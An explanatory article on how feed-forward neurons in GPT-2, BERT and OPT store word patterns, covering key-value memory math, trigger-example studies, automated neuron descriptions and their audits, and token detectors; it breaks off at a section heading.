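# Feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 and BERT-style language models: what their activations show about stored word sequences

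## What feed-forward layers compute

BERT and GPT-2 are language models, neural networks that learn to predict words from large amounts of text. Google published BERT in 2018, and OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019. Researchers still study their internals partly because both are much smaller than current systems. The weights are public, and a whole model fits on an ordinary computer.

GPT-2 and BERT both use the transformer design, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between the words of a text, and feed-forward layers, which process each word position separately and hold most of the weights. One influential account treats every hidden unit of a feed-forward layer (a neuron) as a stored association. Contexts of a certain kind activate the neuron, which then makes the words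 that tend to come next more likely. If this account is right, researchers should be able to find the neurons that make a model continue "New" with "York". The account is based on simple arithmetic, but how far it is right has to be tested empirically.

### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 of them. The model turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers (768 in BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting point of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every attention and feed-forward layer adds its output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of language models, write one round of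 updates as

$$x^{mid} = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x^{next} = x^{mid} + \mathrm{FF}(x^{mid})$$

Each layer adds to the stream, so the final vector is a sum of contributions, and we can measure how large each one is. This description is slightly idealised because transformers also normalise their vectors (they subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation), a step that Zhang and colleagues leave out of their equations. The original design, which BERT follows, normalises after every addition. GPT-2 normalises the input to each layer but not the stream itself, so the sum describes GPT-2 more accurately than BERT.

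Token positions exchange information only through attention. Each position produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The model takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys of the other positions, then applies a softmax, which exponentiates each result and divides it by the total to give positive weights that add up to 1. It uses those weights to average the values. The feed-forward layer comes next and applies the same function separately at every position. At the word "New" in "the train to New", the layer can use only the information about "train" that attention has already copied into the vector at "New". Any neuron that responds to a sequence of words therefore depends on attention.

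### What GPT-2 and BERT predict

GPT-2 predicts the next token. It assigns a probability to a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens to its left:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

A mask in the attention layers prevents each position from receiving information from later ones, so the model makes a prediction at every position in a single pass through a text.

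BERT is trained to predict missing words from the context on both sides. *BERT* (2018), by Devlin, Chang and colleagues, explains that a model with access to both sides of a word could otherwise predict it trivially, since the word would reach its own position indirectly through the other positions. To prevent this, the training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of these with a special mask token and 10% with random words, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model then has to recover the original tokens.

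In GPT-2, a neuron at a given position can respond only to the text up to that point, and its output is most naturally read as favouring words likely to follow. In BERT, a neuron can also respond to text after its position, and its output relates to a predicted word only at a masked position, where it favours words that would fit the gap.

BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2 are similar in size. BERT-base has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all. Devlin and colleagues chose that size to match OpenAI's first GPT model, and they describe the two architectures as nearly identical apart from the attention mask. *GPT-2 Decoder Language Model*, a set of online study notes, lists the smallest GPT-2 at 117 million parameters, the same as the first GPT. GPT-2 small therefore also has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons.

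### The formula

Vaswani and colleagues defined the feed-forward layer as two matrix multiplications with a simple non-linear function in between. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, rewrote it, without the bias terms, as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)V$$

Here *x* is the vector at one token position, and *K* and *V* are matrices with one row per neuron. The function *f* acts on each number separately. In the original transformer it is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying out the matrices gives a sum over neurons:

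$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each neuron *i* has a key vector $k_i$, which is its row of *K*, and a value vector $v_i$, which is its row of *V*. The dot product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the current vector $x$ points in a similar direction to $k_i$. The function *f* turns this dot product into the neuron's activation, and the layer adds $v_i$ to the residual stream in proportion to that activation. The full version also has a bias for each neuron, which shifts the threshold at which the neuron becomes active, and one constant vector that the layer adds for every input.

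The feed-forward layer is usually four times as wide as the stream, so *K* and *V* together hold 8*d*² weights, compared with 4*d*² in the attention layer. This is why feed-forward layers are often said to hold two thirds of a model's parameters, but that figure leaves out the word vectors. In BERT-base, feed-forward weights make up about 57 million of the 110 million total parameters, or about half.

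To illustrate the sum, suppose a toy model has a two-dimensional stream and three neurons. The text so far is "the train to New", and after attention the vector at "New" is *x* = (2, 1).

- Neuron A has key (1, 0), so its dot product with *x* is 2. Its value vector is (1, 0).
- Neuron B has key (0, −1), so its dot product is −1. Its value vector is (0, 3).
- Neuron C has key (0.5, 1), so its dot product is again 2. Its value vector is (0, 0.5).

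ReLU turns the dot products into activations of 2, 0 and 2. The layer's output is 2 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 3) + 2 × (0, 0.5) = (2, 1). The output equals the input here only by coincidence.

### Why "memory"

The words "key" and "value" come from an older kind of network component, the neural key-value memory. It stores pairs of vectors, compares an input with all the keys, and returns an average of the values:

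$$\mathrm{MN}(x) = \sum_i p_i\, v_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp(x \cdot k_i)$$

The memory formula differs from the feed-forward formula only in the middle function, which is softmax in the memory and ReLU in the transformer. Softmax weights add up to a fixed total, so a larger weight for one stored item leaves less for the others. In the toy model, the weights would be about 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, so neuron B would contribute a little even though its key points away from the input. Doubling the input would leave the weights close to one half, zero and one half, whereas ReLU activations would double. ReLU activations can also all be zero, or a thousand of them can be large at once. "Memory" in the feed-forward case therefore means a weighted sum of stored vectors, with no built-in tendency to retrieve one of them.

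Geva and colleagues credit the comparison to Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), who showed in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* that replacing ReLU with softmax and dropping the biases turns a feed-forward layer into attention over a fixed set of learned keys and values. Sukhbaatar and colleagues then built a transformer without feed-forward layers, added such fixed vectors to its attention layers, and reported results competitive with ordinary transformers. The idea may be older. According to Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, an early version of *Attention Is All You Need* had an appendix that interpreted the two feed-forward matrices as attention over parameters.

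The sum over neurons holds for any network of this shape, even an untrained one with random weights, so it doesn't show that the stored pairs mean anything. In 2020, Geva and colleagues conjectured that in trained models each key captures a pattern in the preceding text and the matching value represents the words that follow that pattern. The algebra would hold even if this conjecture were false, so experiments are needed to test it.

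There is some reason to expect the first half of it, at least loosely. Irie and colleagues revive a result from the 1960s showing that, after plain gradient descent, a linear layer's weight matrix equals its random starting point plus a sum of every input the layer received in training, each multiplied by its error signal. Applied to *K*, this means a neuron's key vector is a weighted blend of the contexts the layer met in training, so one would expect it to resemble some of them. But the blend includes an enormous number of contexts, and a person may not be able to name what they have in common. The identity is also exact only for plain gradient descent, whereas Devlin and colleagues trained BERT with Adam, which rescales the updates. Irie and colleagues tried the identity on small image classifiers and a recurrent language model, not on transformers.

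### What counts as an active neuron

With ReLU, a neuron is active if its activation is above zero, and otherwise it contributes nothing. Geva and colleagues ran their experiments on a ReLU model trained on Wikipedia text, so "active" has this meaning in their results.

BERT and GPT-2 use a smoother function, the Gaussian error linear unit, or GELU. *NPE* (2021), a hardware design for running BERT, gives it as

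$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt{2})\right]$$

GELU multiplies its input *z* by the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below *z*. Large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged, and large negative inputs come out close to zero. Between them, the output dips slightly below zero, to about −0.17 when *z* is near −0.75. Activations are therefore almost never exactly zero, so anyone who counts active neurons in GPT-2 has to pick a threshold.

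The dip can matter. Under GELU the toy activations become 1.95, −0.16 and 1.95. Neuron B, whose activation was zero before, now subtracts 0.16 × (0, 3) from the stream, and the layer's output changes from (2, 1) to about (1.95, 0.50). The second coordinate falls by half because neuron B's value vector is long enough to make a small negative activation significant.

Many newer models use gated layers, which Zhang and colleagues describe in a version called SwiGLU. Each neuron gets an additional input vector $g_i$, and its activation is a product:

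$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot k_i)$$

SiLU is another smooth relative of ReLU. The second factor, $x \cdot k_i$, can take any sign and size, so a gated neuron can have a large negative activation. With $x \cdot g_i = 3$ and $x \cdot k_i = -2$, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron adds a large negative multiple of its value vector to the layer's output. A search that collects only the texts with the highest activations will miss the texts where the activation is strongly negative. This is one reason to check findings from a ReLU model before applying them to a gated one.

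### From vectors to words

A value vector is a list of 768 numbers that people can't interpret directly. The usual way to interpret it is vocabulary projection, which applies the model's last step early. In that step, the model takes the dot product of the final residual stream vector with an output vector for each word in the vocabulary. These dot products are the words' scores, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. Vocabulary projection instead multiplies an internal vector, such as a value vector, by the output word vectors to see which words' scores it raises or lowers.

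Suppose the toy vocabulary has three words, with output vectors (1, 0) for "York", (0, 1) for "Delhi" and (−1, 0) for "the". Projecting the ReLU layer's output (2, 1) gives scores of 2, 1 and −2, which the softmax converts to probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. (The GELU version gives 0.80, 0.19 and 0.02, with neuron B's slightly negative activation lowering the score for "Delhi".) The same projection can be applied to a single neuron's value vector. Neuron A's value vector raises "York" and lowers "the", while those of B and C raise "Delhi". As long as a neuron's activation is positive, its size changes how strongly the neuron raises or lowers each word's score, but not how the neuron ranks the words.

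Vocabulary projection assumes that a given direction in the residual stream means the same thing at every depth. Geva and colleagues call their own use of this assumption naive. It is partly justified, because whatever an early layer adds stays in the stream and reaches the output. But every later layer also takes that addition as input and may react to it, and vocabulary projection captures only the direct effect on the output. In GPT-2, the direct effect is nearly all of what a last-layer neuron contributes, but it may be a small part of what a second-layer neuron contributes. Unrelated words at the top of a second-layer neuron's projection are therefore weak evidence that the neuron does nothing sensible.

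The prediction heads (the components that turn the final vector into probabilities) complicate matters further. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, write them out. With LN for the normalisation step and *E* for the matrix of word vectors, GPT-2 computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{LN}(x)\,E)$$

BERT first passes the vector through one more weight matrix and another GELU:

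$$x' = \mathrm{GELU}(xW + b), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{LN}(x')\,E + b_{last})$$

BERT applies a non-linear transformation to its final hidden state before multiplying it by the word vectors. Multiplying a neuron's value vector directly by the word vectors skips this step. The non-linearity also means that the combined effect of several neurons is not the sum of their separate effects. Word lists read off BERT neurons therefore deserve more suspicion than those from GPT-2.

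Kobayashi and colleagues also found that part of a model's preference for common words comes from the prediction head, whose normalisation step ends by adding a fixed vector. When they removed this vector from GPT-2 small, the divergence between the model's average prediction and the word frequencies of its training text rose from 0.14 to 0.83, and rare words gained probability. In the largest GPT-2, the divergence rose only from 0.14 to 0.17. So when GPT-2 small favours a word like "the", the feed-forward neurons may not be responsible.

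### Three kinds of evidence about a neuron

One can study which texts activate a neuron, which words its value vector makes more likely, or how altering the neuron changes the prediction. Researchers usually alter a neuron by ablation, which means setting its activation to zero or another fixed value, such as its average, and running the model again. In the toy model, these approaches lead to different conclusions about which neuron matters. With all three neurons in place, the layer's output gives "York" a probability of 0.72.

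| Neuron | Activation | Word its value vector raises most | Probability of "York" after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | York | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | Delhi (strongly) | 0.72 |
| C | 2 | Delhi (weakly) | 0.87 |

Neurons A and C are equally active, but ablation shows that A supports the prediction while C works against it. Judged by its value vector alone, neuron B appears to have the strongest effect, yet it contributes nothing for this text. The survey by Zhang and colleagues classes activation size and vocabulary projection as correlational evidence and interventions as strong causal evidence, but warns that interventions can produce artefacts. If a neuron's activation is rarely zero in normal use, setting it to zero gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training.

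Ablation is also slow, since testing every neuron in BERT-base separately would take 36,864 runs of the model for a single prediction. Attribution is faster. It estimates the effect of removing a neuron by multiplying the neuron's activation by its gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the activation changes. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all neurons.

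For neuron A, the estimated drop in the probability of "York" is 0.42, whereas the true drop is 0.51. The two differ because the softmax is curved and the gradient gives only the slope at one point. Integrated gradients, a refinement of this method, averages the slope along the whole path from a baseline, such as zero, to the actual activation. For a single neuron with a baseline of zero, it recovers the 0.51 exactly but requires several backward passes instead of one. For many neurons at once, it divides their joint effect among them, and a neuron's share may differ from the effect of ablating it alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat gradient scores as a way to shortlist neurons, which they then check by ablation.

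## Finding the text patterns that activate a neuron

Geva and colleagues conjectured that a neuron's key vector captures a pattern in the preceding text. To test this, they collected the texts that activated a neuron most strongly and asked people what those texts had in common. Researchers still use this method, though they now mostly use language models instead of people to identify the pattern. It nearly always produces a description, but it is much less clear how well the description fits the neuron.

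### The WikiText-103 experiment

The model was a 16-layer transformer with 247 million parameters that Baevski and Auli published in 2019. Like GPT-2, it predicts the next token, but it was trained only on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, for a total of 65,536. Geva and colleagues studied 160 of them, ten picked at random from each layer.

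The researchers split the training text into sentences and computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence. "I love dogs" has three prefixes ("I", "I love" and "I love dogs"). The activation for a prefix is the neuron's activation at its last token. Each token ends exactly one prefix, so a text of over 100 million tokens gave over 100 million activations per neuron. For each neuron, the researchers kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations and called them trigger examples.

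For each neuron, a graduate student in natural language processing then read the 25 trigger examples. The student looked for patterns that occurred in at least three examples, described each one in words, and classified it as "shallow" (such as a recurring word or phrase) or "semantic" (such as a recurring topic). One example could contain several patterns.

| Layer | Neuron | Pattern | Class | One trigger example |
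|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 449 | Ends with "substitutes" | Shallow | In German service, they were used as substitutes |
| 6 | 2546 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" | Both | Aircraft from all four carriers attacked the Australian base |
| 10 | 2997 | Being part of something | Semantic | He was also a part of the Indian delegation |
| 13 | 2989 | Ends with a time range | Semantic | Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until |
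| 16 | 1935 | Television shows | Semantic | From the original NBC daytime version, archived |

The students found at least one pattern for every one of the 160 neurons, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. Depending on the layer, 65% to 80% of the trigger examples fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, where the examples often shared their last word. In layers 10 to 16, the examples more often shared a topic but little wording.

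Geva and colleagues published all 25 examples for one neuron, number 895 in layer 5. The student described a shallow pattern, text that ends with the word "press", and a semantic pattern, text about the press or news. By my count, 21 of the 25 examples end with "press", which supports the shallow label. They include "It requires players to press", "At the post-match press" and "The company receives bad press", and one is about a wrestling move, so the neuron is active for several unrelated senses of the word. Another example ends with "news" and has only the semantic label, and the other three fit neither pattern.

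The researchers also ran an automated test. They sampled 1,600 neurons (100 per layer) and took the top 50 trigger examples for each. They then deleted the first token, the last token or a random one from each example and measured how much the activation changed. Activations depended more on the end of an example than on its beginning. Deleting the last token changed the activation less in the upper layers, which fits the students' impression that neurons there respond less to particular words.

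The strong effect in the lower layers is partly a result of the test's design, because removing the last token changes the position where the activation is measured. "The company receives bad press" becomes "The company receives bad", so the activation now comes from the position of "bad". In a lower layer, the residual stream at that position probably still consists largely of the vector for "bad", so almost any neuron's activation would change. The weaker effect in the upper layers is more informative, because it suggests that attention has copied enough of the context to the new position for the neuron to keep more of its activation.

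### What the labels leave open

The students saw only the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most strongly. In the same model, Geva and colleagues found that a typical prefix activates 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer, so an average neuron is active on at least a tenth of all prefixes, or roughly 10 million in the training text. The 25 examples are about one in 400,000 of those. A neuron whose 25 strongest activations are all on "press" could be weakly active on a thousand other words, and those weaker activations also affect the model's output.

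Because only one student read each neuron's examples, we also can't tell how often two readers would have agreed. The list for the "press" neuron suggests they might not have agreed completely. The student gave the news label to "Groening told the press" but not to an example in which game developers told the "gaming press" something. At least a dozen of the examples concern video games or sport, but the student did not record this as a pattern. Perhaps the neuron has something to do with games, or perhaps Wikipedia has a lot of articles about them. Two of the leftover examples end in "switched", one short of the threshold of three.

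Geva and colleagues justified that threshold by arguing that a pattern would be unlikely to occur three times in randomly drawn sentences. They did not report testing this by giving the students random sentences. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test, with the same minimum of three sentences per pattern. Pairs of annotators read random sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the sets, and exactly one did in another 38%. A single annotator would therefore find a pattern in about a third of random sets (14% plus half of 38%), even though these sets had only ten sentences and the students' had 25.

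So finding a pattern for all 160 neurons is less impressive than it sounds. The coverage of 65% to 80% is stronger evidence, but reaching it took an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, each of which needed to cover only about five of the 25 examples. Many of these neurons may be polysemantic, in which case no single pattern would describe them.

### The illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to find what individual neurons in BERT mean. They used "neurons" to refer to the 768 coordinates of the final residual stream vector, not the hidden units of a feed-forward layer. They took this vector at the special token at the start of every BERT input, where it serves as a summary of the whole sentence.

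One study ran 624,712 sentences through BERT-base. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For a given coordinate, the study found the ten sentences with the highest values in each corpus.

Among the Quora questions, the top sentences for coordinate 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In the novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who used only one corpus would have described the coordinate clearly and confidently, but that description would have failed on the others. Across the four corpora, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate.

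The researchers then repeated the procedure, sorting the sentences by their dot products with random vectors. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Average sentences in the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of one coordinate | 25 | 80% | 6.8 |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 6.9 |
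| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 5.1 |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported no confidence intervals. With so few sets, the difference between 80% and 82% is not meaningful, while the gap to 14% is far too large to be due to chance. The top sentences do have something in common, but they have just as much in common for a direction that nobody has reason to think the model uses.

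A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose that, among the Quora questions, those about songs have vectors near (5, 3) and those about cooking have vectors near (1, 4). In the novels, sentences about pockets are near (4, −6) and sentences about the weather are near (0, −5). If we sort each corpus by the first coordinate, songs come top in the Quora questions and pockets come top in the novels. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each top group therefore looks coherent, even if the first coordinate stands for neither songs nor pockets.

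Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence for both parts of this explanation. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy, so the corpora occupy different regions. The distances between top sentences resembled those between close neighbours more in sets with a pattern than in sets without one. This result is statistically significant but weak (an overlap of 0.026 against 0.010, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions). The number of patterns found also depended on the annotator, ranging from 0.56 per set for the most sceptical to 1.6 for the most generous.

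BERT's coordinates do carry some information that holds across corpora, although the ten top sentences are a poor way to find it. The researchers took 915 common tokens and checked whether each one became steadily more or less frequent as a coordinate's value increased through five equal bands. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of coordinate-token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four corpora, but the rate expected by chance would be less than one in ten million if the corpora were independent.

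These percentages do not apply directly to feed-forward neurons. Each feed-forward neuron has its own non-linearity, which a coordinate of the residual stream lacks, so training is more likely to align a pattern with an individual neuron than with an individual coordinate. However, the WikiText-103 experiment lacks a needed control, because Geva and colleagues did not report sorting prefixes by a random vector instead of a key vector. In layer 1, the stream still consists largely of the last token's own vector, so the top prefixes for a random vector would quite possibly share their last word too.

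### Automated descriptions of GPT-2 XL

Reading trigger examples by hand is slow, and GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400). In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe every one of them.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the OpenAI team used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations and listed the activation next to each token. GPT-4 then wrote a short description, such as "days of the week".

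The team's main innovation was a way to score these descriptions. They gave GPT-4 a description and some new excerpts and had it predict the neuron's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Each score came from ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explain that random excerpts alone would rarely activate the neuron.

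A description can predict activations well and still miss what matters for the model's output. Bills and colleagues therefore also defined an ablation score. They replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones, ran GPT-2 XL again, and compared its next-token probabilities with the normal ones:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{JSD}(p_{sim}, p)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{JSD}(p_{mean}, p)\right]}$$

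Here *p* is the model's normal prediction, $p_{sim}$ is its prediction with the simulated activations, and $p_{mean}$ is its prediction with the neuron fixed at its average activation. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. A score of 1 means the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 means they do no better than fixing the neuron at its average. This score takes a lot of computation, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

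According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the vast majority of the descriptions had low correlation scores. Over 1,000 neurons, well under 1% of the total, had a score of at least 0.8, and OpenAI called most of the well-described neurons "not very interesting". Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for layer 10. Scores were lower in deeper layers and when the model being studied was larger. Descriptions by people scored better than GPT-4's.

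The wording of the prompt doesn't seem to be the main reason. Lee and colleagues tried four simpler formats, such as plain text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens. GPT-4's descriptions of random neurons scored 0.12 with the original format and with each new one. The new formats did help GPT-3.5, a weaker model, whose best score rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Lee and colleagues also retested neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, and these averaged 0.23. Some of the drop is because they had to use a weaker model for the simulation, but choosing neurons for their high scores also selects some whose first scores were high by chance.

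Some neurons may have no short description. Bills and colleagues tested this idea by searching for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that GPT-4 could describe well. In layer 10 they found directions with an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the individual neurons. However, the search had optimised the directions for this score.

### An audit of the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions that looked most successful, sampling 300 of the about 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all text that fits the description and on nothing else.

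A description of the text that activates a neuron can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad because it covers many texts that don't activate the feature, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "stop" after "won't".

Huang and colleagues tested for both failures. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted a description and write a sentence with each one, then checked whether the neuron activated on it. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the description.

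The neuron was active on 64% of the text that fitted its description (the precision), and 50% of the text that activated it fitted the description (the recall). One neuron that GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for descriptions paired with random neurons. So the descriptions contain information, but they are unreliable even for the best 0.5% of neurons. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active, which is a demanding standard for descriptions written from the strongest activations alone.

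How can a description with a correlation of 0.8 or more be wrong so often? Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the description "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong. The score will reveal this only if "2001" turns up among the five random excerpts, and if a share *p* of all excerpts contain it, the chance of that is

$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

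If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the error goes unnoticed 99.5% of the time. Among the 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so a higher original score did not indicate a more accurate description.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons have the effects that their descriptions suggest. For example, if certain neurons in GPT-2 XL represent the year, then copying their activations from the prompt "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer "2001". The researchers tried this with several tasks, including unit conversion, verb tense and capital cities. They ranked the neurons in a layer by how confidently GPT-4 had linked them to the relevant concept, then copied the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on.

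Neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions changed the output about as often as neurons chosen at random. Numbers were the only exception, and even there the effect was much smaller than for neurons that the researchers chose by measuring activations on the test words. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. The information was spread over hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

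Part of the trouble is that many descriptions are vague, which makes them hard to prove wrong. Over 30% of them contain the phrase "related to". Another common form is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which doesn't make clear whether a question mark should activate the neuron.

### Descriptions since 2025

Automated descriptions have improved since then. According to *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), automated descriptions from 2024 for the neurons of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored higher than human ones on automated measures. Recent methods also try to fix particular faults of the 2023 work, such as allowing only one description per neuron.

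*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) allows a neuron to have several descriptions. A language model first lists every condition that might explain the texts that activate the neuron most strongly. The system splits this list into separate conditions and groups those with similar meanings. It then writes one description per group, measures how well the description predicts the neuron's activations, and uses the score to revise it. Gains level off after about five rounds of revision. Liu and colleagues tested four layers in each of three models.

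| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

These scores are much higher than the 0.12 for random GPT-2 XL neurons, but they measure performance on an easier task. Liu and colleagues score each description only on the texts in its own group, so it doesn't have to account for the neuron's other meanings. The number of meanings depends on how the system groups the conditions, so comparing the models in the table with each other is probably safer than taking "five meanings" literally.

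A neuron can have several meanings even if one description of it scores well. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into more specific subunits, describes a neuron in Gemma 3 270M that had an automated interpretability score of 0.93 but was active on both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

Gated layers can produce large negative activations, so they need a further change. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a system that writes separate descriptions for a neuron's positive and negative activations and uses the one that matches the activation's sign in a given text. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* makes the same distinction but starts from the neuron's weights, which it relates to words in the vocabulary. A description based on weights does not depend on which texts are in a corpus, so it should avoid one cause of the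 illusion in BERT.

The choice of texts still matters a great deal for most methods. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examined descriptions of features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a larger set of features. In one experiment, it drew ten texts at random from the 100 that most activated a feature, wrote a description, and repeated this five times. Such choices, including the choice of corpus, accounted for most of the variation in scores. A small difference between two methods' published scores may therefore be weak evidence that one method is better.

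Other systems test their own descriptions. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents InterpAgent, which proposes a hypothesis, runs specific tests of it, revises it, and adds causal interventions. This is closer to what Huang and colleagues asked for. But such systems are hard to evaluate, because the usual test is whether they can reproduce a published analysis. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that the language model running the system may have memorised that analysis. GPT-2 is presumably among the worst models for this test, since researchers have published so much about it.

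The data used to score explanations can also contain shortcuts. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined stored tests for features of GPT-2 small, in which a language model must decide whether the marked tokens in a text fit a description. The texts that activate the feature are 17 tokens long, and the strongest activation is always on the ninth token. In the other texts, the marks almost never fall on the ninth token. A scorer could therefore get the right answer from the position of the marks without reading the description. When the position and the correct answer disagreed, language models rarely followed the position, but there were only 16 such cases per model.

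## Neurons that detect particular words and n-grams

Trigger examples show only a neuron's strongest activations. A stricter approach is to record every activation and check whether a few words or phrases account for nearly all of them. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis did this in *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) for OPT, a family of next-token models that Meta released in 2022. OPT uses ReLU, so an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero, and there is no need to choose a threshold for counting a neuron as active.

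The researchers ran models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters on over 5 million tokens of text, including Wikipedia articles, Reddit comments, maths problems and computer code. At each token, they recorded only whether each neuron was active. They loaded one layer at a time, so a single GPU was enough even for the largest model.

### Token detectors

A token detector is a neuron that is active if and only if the current token belongs to a small set, whatever came before it. Voita and colleagues looked for detectors in three steps.

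1. Keep the neurons for which one to five tokens account for at least 95% of the activations.
2. For each of these neurons, list the tokens on which it is active at least 95% of the times they appear.
3. Count the neuron as a detector if the listed tokens together account for at least 95% of its activations.

Suppose a neuron is active 1,000 times: 600 times on "weather", 370 times on "Weather" and 30 times on other tokens. Two tokens account for 97% of its activations, so it passes the first step. If the text contains "weather" 610 times and "Weather" 380 times, the neuron is active on 98% and 97% of those occurrences, so it counts as a detector. But if "Weather" appears 900 times, the neuron is active on only 41% of them, and "Weather" is removed from the list. The neuron then fails because the remaining token, "weather", accounts for only 60% of its activations.

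A token detector has a precision and a recall of at least 95%, although Voita and colleagues chose the tokens and checked them on the same text. This standard is much higher than the one the best GPT-4 descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons met in the audit by Huang and colleagues.

The 66B model has 5,351 token detectors, or about one in 440 of the neurons in its 64 layers of 36,864. Most detectors respond to variants of a single word that differ in capitalization, ending, or whether there is a space in front.

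The detectors in the 66B model together cover over 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of OPT's vocabulary, but no single layer covers more than 1,500. Each layer mostly covers tokens that no earlier layer covers. Voita and colleagues therefore compare the layers to an ensemble that divides the vocabulary among its members. In the smaller models, the number of detectors rises over the first layers and then falls. In models with 13 billion parameters or more, even the first layer has many detectors.

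### Bigrams and trigrams

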